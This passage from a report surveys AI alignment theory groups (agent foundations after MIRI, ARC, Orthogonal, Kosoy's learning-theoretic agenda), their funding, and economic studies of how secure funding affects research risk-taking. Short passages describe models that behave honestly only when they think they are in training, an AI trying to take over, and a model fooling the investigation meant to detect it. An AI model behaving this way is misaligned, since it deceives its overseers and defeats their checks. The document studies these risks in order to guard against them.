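AFFINE has since turned mainly to training people. In spring 2026 it held a month-long seminar at Hostačov, near Prague, with food and lodging paid for. AFFINE announced that the mentors included Demski, Ramana Kumar and Paul Rapoport, who had been one of Demski's trainees a year earlier. Participants spent much of the time tutoring each other. In its account of the event, AFFINE argued that researchers still lack satisfactory ways even to state the core problems of alignment.

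AFFINE wants to hold a second seminar in January and start a longer fellowship, and it eventually hopes to build a hub that can support several research organisations. In its fundraising appeal, it complains that incentives in the field are "heavily tilted against" open-ended and confusing research. For now, the seminar is only partly evidence about agent foundations, because it covered superintelligence alignment in general and some of the mentors pursue quite different agendas.

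### Old problems, new results

Demski's main programme, which he calls tiling agents, is the clearest case of continuity. He studies whether an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor will pass on a property its makers care about, such as leaving its off-switch alone. If each new version keeps the property, the property repeats like a pattern of tiles.

Copying a property is fairly easy when the successor is a simple machine, but harder when the successor is at least as intelligent as its builder. The builder can't predict in detail what such a successor will do, so it has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. The institute was already working on this problem in late 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, and later named the problem Vingean reflection. Demski now also applies it to people, asking when a human can justifiably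 trust an AI system.

Demski has published two papers on the subject since leaving. In *Understanding Trust*, which he drafted in 2024, an agent can modify itself only through certain special actions, and it knows exactly what they do and that they will work. *Communication & Trust*, from 2025, drops that assumption. Any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, as when a robot moving a heavy box accidentally pulls out its own power cable. This is closer to the situation of a real machine. He considers the second paper an incremental improvement on the first. That seems fair, but small improvements like this are what one would expect from a research programme that is still going.

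Another project uses logical induction directly. Demski mentors at MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. His MATS page, *Abram Demski*, describes a project with two logical inductors, the idealised reasoners from the 2016 paper. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress by AI. The task is to work out when one should trust the other.

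Under standard probability theory, an AI system that had only thought for longer could never teach a human anything, which would make this problem almost trivial. Logical inductors learn by thinking, so one may have good reason to rely on another's probabilities for statements it has not yet had time to check. The problem can be posed properly only because Garrabrant and his colleagues had found a workable model of such a reasoner nine or ten years earlier. MATS also prefers applicants to Demski's stream who are familiar with logical induction, though it requires only that they can handle proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility.

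Eisenstat has meanwhile developed a theory of how minds form concepts, called condensation. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a long exposition of the theory, compares it to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Both are meant to explain when it makes sense to posit a hidden variable behind one's observations, as a doctor posits an infection behind a fever and a cough. Demski hopes the theory will help researchers define notions like agency and corrigibility in a way that still works when an AI system changes its basic concepts, but it has not yet done so.

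A simple count of the field's output can mislead because the papers fall under several headings. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Demski's two papers under tiling agents and those of Eisenstat and Garrabrant under natural abstractions. None of these four papers is among its ten entries for agent foundations. Several of those ten come from people outside the old team. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, for example, wrote about how existing mathematical models of an ideal agent fail when the agent is embedded in its environment.

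### Newcomers, conferences and numbers

Demski's trainees are useful evidence because they had no career in agent foundations to protect. Four of them joined a project he ran in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try this kind of research. Two, Rapoport and Norman Hsia, co-authored *Understanding Trust*. The project's weekly meetings continued after the programme ended.

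Agent foundations now also has its own series of conferences. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, the third was to bring about 35 people to Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with logical induction and decision theory on the programme. Iliad also runs a larger gathering on mathematical approaches to alignment, first held in the summer of 2024, just as the MIRI team was breaking up. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at the August 2026 gathering, but agent foundations was only one topic there, so the conference of 35 better indicates the size of the agenda's active community.

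Most of those 35 probably don't work on it full time. The Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers worked on tiling agents in 2025, but gives no figure for agent foundations as a whole. It estimates 50 to 100 for sparse coding and 100 to 200 for other efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks. These ranges are very wide, but the highest estimate for tiling agents is still only a fifth of the lowest estimate for sparse coding.

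### Scores for four years

In the scores below, agent foundations counts as one agenda, whatever heading its papers appear under. The 2024 column covers the months after the team left MIRI.

| Sign | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid researchers | Yes, at MIRI | Yes, at MIRI | In doubt | A few, mostly on short grants |
| Same problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New results that use old ones | Yes | Hard to judge from outside | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, on a small scale |
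| Institutional home | Yes, as MIRI's main agenda | Yes, as one agenda of several | No | Partial |

The score for 2020 is uncertain because MIRI's policy was to keep most results internal, which left outsiders with an incomplete record of what its researchers had built on. Of the other scores, the one for an institutional home in 2026 is the most debatable. It is not a plain yes because AFFINE's known research grants are small and Eisenstat's programme has its own funding, partly through MIRI, although MATS lists AFFINE as Demski's employer.

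By these measures, agent foundations survived the loss of its team, though as a smaller field with less money. It also depends heavily on Demski. He is the only researcher listed under tiling agents in the 2025 review, and he also wrote the exposition of Eisenstat's theory, trained several of the newcomers and taught at AFFINE's first seminar. If he ran out of money in 2027, the tiling programme would depend on people who had worked on it for two or three years at most, and on a few, like Payor, who pursue their own lines of research.

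## Smaller theory groups and how they were funded

MIRI's history alone cannot show the effects of secure funding, because the institute's money, its leaders' opinions and its research all changed over the same few years, and no similar institute did the same work without secure funding. The closest comparison is with a few smaller groups that have worked on similarly abstract problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. Orthogonal wanted to write a safe goal for an AI system as a formula. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI has supported, is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents.

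The finances of smaller theory groups are harder to follow than MIRI's. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was intended to show funders which agendas already had money and how much, but this proved hard to do. Grant announcements give amounts and dates, but often not how long the money was meant to last.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. One of the first problems it worked on was eliciting latent knowledge, which a visitor illustrates with a bank robbery in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Suppose an AI system learns to predict what a security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may correctly predict a normal picture, even though its internal model of the world includes the burglar. The problem is how to make the system report what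 its internal model contains. The visitor thought the problem made sense philosophically, but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

In 2025 ARC took up the narrower goal of beating random sampling. The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This works badly for rare events. If a model does something disastrous once in a million cases, a test of ten thousand cases will miss it about 99% of the time. ARC wants to estimate these frequencies by analysing the network itself.

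Mathematicians can already do this for simpler quantities. For example, number theory shows that roughly 1 in 230 numbers of about 100 digits is prime, so nobody has to test a large sample. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a method of this kind can do at least as well as sampling on any quantity that sampling can estimate. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, describes how the team moved to very simple networks with random weights to work on the conjecture.

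The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it made the change because the new goal was more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adds that progress that year was the fastest its author had seen since starting there as an intern in 2022. That is an insider's impression, but the new goal does make progress easier to check, because researchers can test whether an estimate beats sampling.

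Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and explained the larger plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC would find explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train networks against those predictions. An explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan depends on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

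#### ARC's money

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 for general support in early 2022. That November it added $1.25 million over two years for the same purpose, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists no other grants to the group. Jaan Tallinn gave more, $2.18 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which summarises tracked donations, mostly from 2022. It also lists $72,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

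ARC also received $1.25 million from the foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. It decided to return the money, which it thought morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this a fairly easy decision, because ARC had spent little of the grant and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". ARC later paid the money back, less expenses. Having other willing funders gave ARC a form of security that the length of its grants doesn't measure.

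There is less evidence for later years. The two-year grant would have run out around the end of 2024. ARC received another $197,000 of Tallinn's money that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). ARC's total assets fell by half in 2024, to $3.7 million, but it also made a single grant of $4.5 million, which Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* takes from ARC's tax filing. That grant was larger than the fall in assets, so ARC's total spending for the year greatly overstates the cost of its theory team. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people worked on the agenda in 2025.

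#### Criticism of ARC's agenda

ARC publishes papers and posts, and has worked with the company AIcrowd to set up a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for estimating the behaviour of random networks. People have also criticised its agenda in detail, including some who know the work well.

One reader of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, Hilton's overview of the agenda, liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious and more collaborative version. The reader thought ARC should test and improve the assumptions people make when they analyse a model, and stop treating its approach as the foundation for a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on explanations began.

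David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote a sequence of posts on obstacles to ARC's plan, and ARC announced it on its website. One difficulty is how to score explanations. A long explanation can cover every detail and a short one can miss something important, so ARC needs a rule that always makes the right trade-off between length and completeness. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* defends the plan by analogy with training a neural network. A network has too few parameters to store separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on. Training finds when to replace such facts with a general theory, though one might have doubted that it could. The analogy makes a good scoring rule seem possible without showing what the rule would be.

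A commenter on Christiano's 2026 post raised the more basic objection that no analysis of a network's internals can settle whether an action counts as help or manipulation, because that depends on what people wanted, what they knew and what happens next. Christiano had already given another reader a partial answer. ARC's method would never report that a model "is trying to take over", but it could be used to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump if the model began a takeover. He conceded that this fails if the model can also fool the investigation, and that part of the problem still needs philosophical work.

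Much of the published criticism is about an older version of the agenda. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that Hilton's overview and Matolcsi's sequence both predate many of the ideas ARC now considers central.

In 2026 ARC was hiring and expected to grow quickly, but it still could not fully explain even the simplest of its target networks. Christiano thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within six to twelve months.

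### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake started Orthogonal in Europe in 2023. Leake wanted to give an AI system a goal written entirely in mathematics that would remain safe however intelligent the system became. Nobody knows how to write "human values" as a formula, so Leake's proposal, called QACI (for "question-answer counterfactual interval"), refers to something easier to specify. A person receives a file containing a question and, perhaps a day later, saves a file containing an answer. The mathematics defines what the person would have saved if the first file had contained something else. Over many such imaginary days, the person could pass notes from one day to the next and work out what the AI system should aim for. The system's goal would be whatever the final answer specifies.

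Readers warned early on that a bad idea might spread from one imaginary day to the next, or that someone in the imagined world might build a hostile AI that takes control of the answers. Leake thought the first unlikely but had no firm answer to it. Leake also suggested that many copies of the person might check each other's work, though probably not well enough to stop a hostile AI.

In the launch announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". Several researchers intended to work full time. Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, but the group was looking for money. Leake also proposed unlisted posts, which do not appear in a site's public listings, as a reasonable default for publishing. Like MIRI, Leake worried that some results might help people build dangerous systems.

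Orthogonal published its main idea in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, where Leake and Persson wrote the proposal out as mathematics and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. At least one exchange beneath the post suggests that useful criticism was hard to get. A reader asked a technical question, and the person who replied gave a tentative answer but was unsure what the question meant.

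Orthogonal soon found a large funder in Tallinn, who supported it in the second half of 2023 through two programmes, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists several overlapping amounts for the group, which total $713,000 under the fund's rules for combining them, nearly three times Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARC. The money was for general support, and the announcement gives no period for it.

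Orthogonal does not appear in the fund's lists for 2024 or 2025. There seems to be no public statement that it has closed, changed its agenda or found another funder, and its status in 2026 is unknown.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. It builds on learning theory, the mathematical study of when a learner that starts out ignorant can be sure of doing well. One common measure is regret, which is how much more reward the learner could have collected by following the best strategy from the start. A good learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time.

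That guarantee usually assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose there are two doors, one leading to a fortune and the other to death, and the only way to tell them apart is to open one. A learner that opens a door may die, and one that never does gives up the fortune, so any rule it follows will do badly forever under some arrangement of the doors. Real environments contain such traps, and part of Kosoy's agenda is a theory of agents that can reason about them.

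A learner that assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses can normally count on finding the truth only if the truth is on the list. This is a problem when its environment includes another agent as complex as itself, because each would need a complete model of the other, including the other's model of it. Kosoy and a colleague, Alex Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid this problem. Its hypotheses can leave part of the environment undescribed, and the agent plans for the worst case that fits the description.

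The eventual aim is to prove that a method of aligning an AI system works, given clearly stated assumptions. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo explains the appeal for beginners: anyone can discuss whether a machine has "goals", but the question is too imprecise to settle in that form.

MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes Kosoy as a research associate at MIRI and a board member of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). The research now has its own group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which consists of Kosoy and Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request on Manifund, Kosoy reports that the group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery and ARIA, a British government research agency.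 MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly.

So MIRI kept supporting the work after other funders joined. This mix of funding probably made the agenda less dependent on the opinions of MIRI's leaders than MIRI's own agent-foundations team was. But the Long-Term Future Fund has now closed, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them wins the right to direct it, is not a dependable source of income.

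The Manifund request was for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher. It raised nothing and received no comments, so Kosoy and Appel learned that nobody on the site would fund it, but not whether anyone had found a fault in the research. Published outside criticism of the agenda is also harder to find than criticism of ARC's, perhaps because few people have learned the mathematics. Kosoy has announced no change of direction comparable to ARC's, but lists the chosen direction turning out largely unsuccessful as a risk of adding a researcher. The group's latest dated grant is from 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000.

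### One funder's record over three rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported all these groups at some point, so its announcements allow a rough comparison. They also list Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how a network's abilities form during training. Timaeus can't be treated as a full case because the grant records include no staff numbers or criticism, but its funding has been unusually regular.

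The table below gives the recommended amounts, mostly for general support. The 2023 column covers only the second half of that year and includes Lightspeed Grants. The table includes the theorist James Payor because his record has a gap.

| Recipient | Late 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Not listed | $197,000 | Not listed |
| Orthogonal | $713,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| CORAL | Not listed | Not listed | $140,000 |
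| ALTER | $339,900 | Not listed | $82,000 |
| Timaeus | $455,400 | $343,000 | $276,000 |
| James Payor | $266,000 | Not listed | $202,000 |
| MIRI | Not listed | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

Only Timaeus appears in every round, and its amount fell each time. In 2025 the fund offered it $276,000, but $206,000 of that was only to match other people's donations, so Timaeus could count on $70,000. ALTER's money was for the whole organisation and may not have gone mainly to Kosoy's agenda.

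A group's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has closed. It may not have applied, the recommenders may have turned it down, or it may have had money from elsewhere. Payor was missing in 2024 but returned in 2025, the year he published a new result. ARC was missing in 2025, which it considered a very good year for its research. Orthogonal's absence from two consecutive rounds is stronger evidence, but only because there is so little other sign of the group.

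### The cases beside MIRI

| Group | Started | Staff | Funders on record | Longest grant on record | Change of direction | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's theory team | 2021 | 1–10 full-time equivalents in 2025 | Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Long-Term Future Fund; FTX money returned | Two years | 2025, to a more concrete goal | Hiring |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | Leake and several others planned | Tallinn; Long-Term Future Fund for Leake | Not stated | None announced | Unknown |
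| Kosoy's agenda | 2018 | Two | MIRI, ARIA, a donor lottery and two funds | Not stated | None announced | No dated record after 2025 |
| Timaeus | By 2023 | Not stated | Tallinn | Not stated | None on record | No dated record after 2025 |
| MIRI | 2000; mainly theory from 2013 | No agent-foundations team since 2024 | Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency donors, many others | Three years, plus a gift spread over five | 2017, 2020 and 2024 | Mainly policy and communications |

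Long grants and long-lasting agendas did not always go together. None of the smaller groups has a recorded grant of more than two years, yet Kosoy's agenda was still going seven years after it began. MIRI had a three-year grant and then a gift spread over five years, but it ended its agent-foundations programme in the fourth year of that gift.

An agenda can also survive with very little activity. Two people kept CORAL going but could not raise the money for a third. Small grants from several funders may keep a committed founder working but be too uncertain to hire anyone who would have to leave a secure job. If so, comparing agendas only by whether they survive will miss much of what longer grants could do.

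The cases can't show how much grant length mattered, because the groups differ in so many other ways. Christiano advises governments and AI developers and works one day a week for a US government centre on AI standards. If ARC lost a grant, he could probably find another. Leake launched Orthogonal as a researcher living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The groups also work on different problems. ARC can try out a new estimation method on a tiny network, while QACI describes a goal for a system that does not yet exist, and there is nothing comparable to test it on.

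Funders tend to offer longer grants to groups they already expect to succeed, and such groups might have survived on short grants too. So even if every group with long grants were doing well and every group without them had closed, the length of the grants might not be the reason.

### The groups nobody hears about

Failed groups are harder to find than successful ones, which publish papers, advertise jobs and apply for grants. A group that has run out of money has little reason to write an account of what happened and no funding to do so.

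This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose ten groups start with three-year grants and ten with one-year grants, and five years later eight of the first ten are still working but only three of the second ten. If the nine closed groups have left no trace, an observer would find only the eleven survivors and conclude that grant length makes no difference, even though the survival rate was 80% with long grants and 30% with short ones.

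Old grant lists partly correct for this, because funders drew them up before anyone knew who would last. The late 2023 list includes $100,400 for "Jha Agent Foundations Research" and $32,500 for "Fox Agency Research". Neither name appears in the fund's 2024 or 2025 lists. These researchers may have taken jobs, found other funders or finished what they set out to do. A proper study of grant length would start by contacting everyone on the list to find out, rather than with the groups that are well known today.

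Arkose is an exception because it explained why it closed. It tried to draw machine-learning professionals into AI safety and was not itself a theory group. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 of these professionals. According to *Arkose is closing*, 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement in the field. Arkose had applied without success to all the major funders of such work and several minor ones. It could have changed its programme to suit them, but it closed because it would soon run out of money and had "little to no feedback" on what they wanted.

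## What studies of scientists show about security and risk

The theory groups are too few and too different from one another to show what secure funding does by itself. Economists have studied a similar question by comparing thousands of scientists' grants and careers, but most of those scientists are biomedical researchers or university professors. The findings may not hold for a small theory institute that has no students, publishes little in journals and has no tenure review.

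### A known method and an untried one

Much of this research starts from an economic model, presented in Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011), of how to pay people who might discover something. In the model, a worker has two periods of work. In each period she can shirk, use an established method whose chance of success is known, or try a new method that will probably do worse but might do much better. Economists call using the established method exploitation and trying the new one exploration.

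To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the known method succeeds with probability 0.4 in each period. The new method has a 0.3 chance of being good, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.9, and a 0.7 chance of being bad, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.1. Its chance of success on a first try is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so a worker with only one period should use the known method.

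With two periods, she can also learn from the first attempt. If the new method succeeds, the chance that it is a good one rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, and its chance of succeeding again is about 0.735. If it fails, its chance of succeeding next time drops to about 0.14, so she goes back to the known method. This plan gives her an average of 0.34 successes in the first period. In the second, it adds 0.34 × 0.735 = 0.25 from the cases where she continues with the new method and 0.66 × 0.4 = 0.264 from the cases where she goes back. The total is 0.854, which is more than the 0.80 from using the known method twice.

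The advantage depends entirely on her seeing the first result before she has to choose again.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method twice | 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| New method, then keep it or go back depending on the result | 0.34 | 0.514 | 0.854 |
| New method, result unseen, then known method | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| New method twice, result unseen | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

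If she can't see the result, the best plan that includes the new method gives 0.74, and exploring no longer pays.

A less promising idea needs a longer horizon. Suppose the new method had only a 0.2 chance of being good. Trying it once, and keeping it only after a success, would give 0.726 expected successes over two periods, compared with 0.80 for the old method. Over four periods it would give 1.658, compared with 1.60. If she could not learn from the results, extra periods would not help, because each use of the new method would slightly lower her expected successes. In theoretical research, a period lasts until something shows whether the approach works, which can take much longer than a grant.

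### What the funder has to promise

So far the worker and her funder want the same thing. Manso's main findings are about a funder who can't see which method the worker is using and has to motivate her by paying for results.

Paying for an early success discourages exploration, because the known method is more likely to produce one. Two successes in a row are better evidence that she explored, since in the example they happen 25% of the time if she explores and 16% of the time if she doesn't. An early success followed by a failure suggests that she used the known method, which produces that result 24% of the time, compared with 9% for exploration. The cheapest contract that gets her to explore therefore pays nothing for an early success alone and a lot for two in a row. It also pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. If the new method is risky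 enough, the contract even pays for an early failure.

The funder must be able to keep such a promise into the second period. Manso proves that a series of one-period contracts always motivates exploration less well than a contract covering both periods, and can't motivate it at all if the new method takes the worker enough extra effort. The worker also needs feedback to know when to change course, so a funder who can judge the first result better than she can must share that judgment with her. She loses nothing by hearing bad news, because the contract has no penalty for early failure.

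Manso also lists job security as essential, but his result on dismissal is mixed. The threat of dismissal discourages the worker from shirking, but it also pushes her towards the known method. The threat can make exploration cheaper to motivate when shirking is the main danger. If the main danger is that she sticks to the known method, the funder should promise to keep her on even after failures that would normally justify dismissal.

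In the example, if a failure in the first period ends the job, exploring still gives slightly more successes on average than the known method (0.59 versus 0.56). But a worker who explores keeps her job only 34% of the time, compared with 40% if she uses the known method. She will therefore choose the known method if she values keeping the job at more than half a success.

Manso thinks tenure works partly through such a promise, because researchers who know they can't lose their jobs will try directions that are likely to fail. But the model assumes that someone can tell success from failure at the end of each period.

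### Running a lemonade stand

People in a laboratory behave much as the model predicts. In Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), subjects ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, recipe, colour and price each time. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district, and subjects could earn slightly more by adjusting it. The best strategy was to move to the school and sell a very different lemonade. Subjects who moved had to change several things at once before they earned as much as they had in the business district.

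About 50 subjects worked under each of three pay schemes. Among those who received half their profits from every round, 40% finished at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those who received half their profits from the last ten rounds only, so that early failures did not reduce their pay.

The fixed-wage subjects are the closest to researchers whose salary is secure and doesn't depend on their results. They explored a lot, but less systematically than the subjects whose pay depended on the later rounds. Only 55% of the fixed-wage subjects carefully recorded what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for the later rounds. A secure wage seems to have freed people to explore, but being paid for later results seems to have given them more reason to learn from what they tried.

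Two more groups had the same late reward but were told that the experiment would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. One of these groups would receive a payment if the experiment ended early. In that group, 65% of subjects finished at the best location, compared with 45% in the other.

Because the experimenters set the pay schemes, these differences are good evidence of cause and effect. Tolerating early failure also encouraged exploration in a second game, about prospecting for gold. But a session lasted about an hour, and all the subjects saw their profit and a hint from customers after every round. The experiment therefore can't show how people with secure pay behave without such quick and plentiful feedback, which is closer to the position of someone working on decision theory.

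### Risky work and grant renewal

Many scientists risk losing their funding. Biomedical researchers in the United States often run their laboratories on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, and must compete to renew them every few years. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed about 45% of them.

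Azoulay and Greenblatt used the papers from each grant to measure its risk in four ways. On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth.

| What counted as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Papers that later researchers cited without citing the earlier work behind them | 11.1 points lower |
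| Topics far from the researcher's own earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that other grantees in the same field were not studying | 4.0 points lower |

These findings are correlations. The comparisons control for factors such as the researcher's age, record and institution, but a review panel may notice weaknesses in a proposal that no database records. Risk is also measured by how the work turned out, so a grant that produced one famous paper and one that nobody read counts as risky whatever the researcher intended. The data also don't show who applied for renewal and who gave up.

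Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think that the panels penalize risk too heavily, although the lower renewal rates might be justified because a sensible funder should turn down some risky projects. First, on most measures the penalty was larger for newcomers and in novel areas of research, where reviewers have the least basis for confidence. Second, when the agency renewed risky grants, patents later cited the resulting papers more often than those from safer grants. That suggests the risky grants had to meet a higher standard, although for one of the four measures the difference reversed after adjusting for what the earlier grant had produced.

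Novel grants, meaning those that used recently introduced combinations of topics, had higher renewal rates. The increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. So reviewers seem to welcome new ideas as long as the ideas are likely to work.

Of the four measures, unusual topics come closest to what makes an agenda heterodox, and they carried the smallest penalty. But everyone in the data had already won over an NIH panel at least once. An agenda that most of the field rejects would probably fail at its first application and never appear in the data, so the four-point penalty likely understates how hard it is to fund. A theory institute funded by private donations avoids these panels, but the study did not measure whether donors are more patient.

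### Howard Hughes investigators

Some researchers take large risks even without secure funding. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers strongly advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it, although his NIH funding would have ended if it had failed. The agency renewed the grant in 1984, and the work later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* but suggest that it may be atypical if incentives matter.

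One study compared NIH grants with more forgiving funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit. HHMI funds scientists rather than specific projects, and in the period studied it usually did so for five years at a time. If it decides not to renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. HHMI's scientists are free to drop an approach that isn't working.

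This security comes with considerable scrutiny. HHMI investigators present their work to each other every year, and at the end of a term they submit their five best papers and defend their record before a panel of distinguished outsiders. The first review is fairly lenient, but the second depends much more on results. The NIH gives applicants written comments of varying quality and offers no meaningful feedback between reviews. So HHMI investigators had both more security and better feedback than NIH grantees.

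Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. On their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least cited paper from before the appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks.

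The study cannot fully separate a treatment effect from a selection effect. HHMI's money and terms may have changed what the scientists did, or HHMI may have picked people who were about to do outstanding work anyway. Either would produce the same gap in the citation figures.

The science blog Nintil argues that selection could explain much of the gap. When HHMI chose the investigators, they already had about twice as many top papers on average as the prize winners. Statistical weighting can correct for differences in the record, but not for what else HHMI's judges learn by looking closely at each candidate's work and plans. Azoulay and colleagues' model explains only about 16% of the variation in who gets chosen. The prize winners' output of top papers also fell after the appointments, which could happen if some of them had matched the investigators' earlier records through luck and then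 returned to their usual level. A different statistical method, which Azoulay and colleagues consider less prone to bias from earlier trends, lowers the estimate from 96% to 43%.

Even 43% would be a large effect. But HHMI provides money, prestige, freedom, time and good criticism all at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect comes from security. The comparison also involves elite scientists. The investigators averaged 29 papers in their first five years, so citation gains of this kind mean little for an institute that publishes a handful of papers in a good year. Its leaders could still copy HHMI's arrangement, including the lenient first review and the panel of outsiders.

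The NIH's Pioneer awards similarly give scientists five years of flexible funding. According to Nintil, evaluators compared 35 early winners with unsuccessful finalists and other groups. The winners produced more highly cited papers, and experts rated their work more highly, although ordinary grants with the same total cost would probably have produced more citations overall. The finalists had slightly weaker records to begin with, so the winners' advantage over them may partly reflect selection here too.

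In an earlier evaluation of the same awards, about 80% of unsuccessful applicants had pursued their ideas at least in part, and 24% had done so completely, using other grants or working without funding. A funder that offers security may therefore get credit for work that would have gone ahead anyway.

### After tenure

Tenure secures a professor's salary but usually not their research funding. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined the papers of 12,611 US professors who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, covering the five years before and the five years after tenure.

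Output rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. It then stayed near the peak in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people in any field stopped publishing.

After tenure, about two thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic, though nearly all kept at least one old one. A larger share of their papers than before combined earlier research in atypical ways, and a smaller share were among the most cited 5% in their field. Papers on new topics did better than further papers on old ones.

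Tripodi and colleagues say that these are correlations. The evidence for an effect of tenure is stronger for output than for novelty. The break in output came at tenure whether people received it six or fourteen years after their doctorate, and it did not appear among similar researchers in Europe, at government laboratories or in university jobs without tenure. Novelty rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure, so some of the increase may come with experience.

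Greater risk-taking is one possible explanation for the drop in highly cited work after tenure, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Bigger risks should lead to more failures and at least some additional big successes, as they did for the HHMI investigators, yet even the absolute number of highly cited papers generally fell after tenure. Some professors may have put in less effort or turned to teaching and administration. Others may have started on problems that take more than five years to produce results, which this study would miss.

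Later review may help explain the contrast between HHMI investigators and tenured professors, since HHMI investigators still faced a serious review after a few years and tenured professors have much less to fear from one. The lemonade-stand subjects on a fixed wage also did worse than those with a late reward. But HHMI chose a tiny elite and gave it a lot of extra money, so the comparison can't establish that the later review made the difference.

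The mathematicians are the most relevant group for a theory institute. A tenured biologist still needs grants to keep her laboratory open, and her doctoral students and junior colleagues need papers for their own careers. Mathematicians face less of this pressure, and an institute like MIRI, which has no students and needs little equipment, faces even less. If secure salaries reduce output anywhere, they should do so where this pressure is weakest.

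The institute also lacks the screening that comes before tenure. Professors spend years showing a department that they can produce good work before they receive tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues studied only those who passed. A young researcher with a permanent post at a nonprofit may not have been through anything comparable. So the fact that few professors stop publishing after tenure is weaker evidence that researchers at such an institute would keep publishing.

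### Who responds to a longer grant

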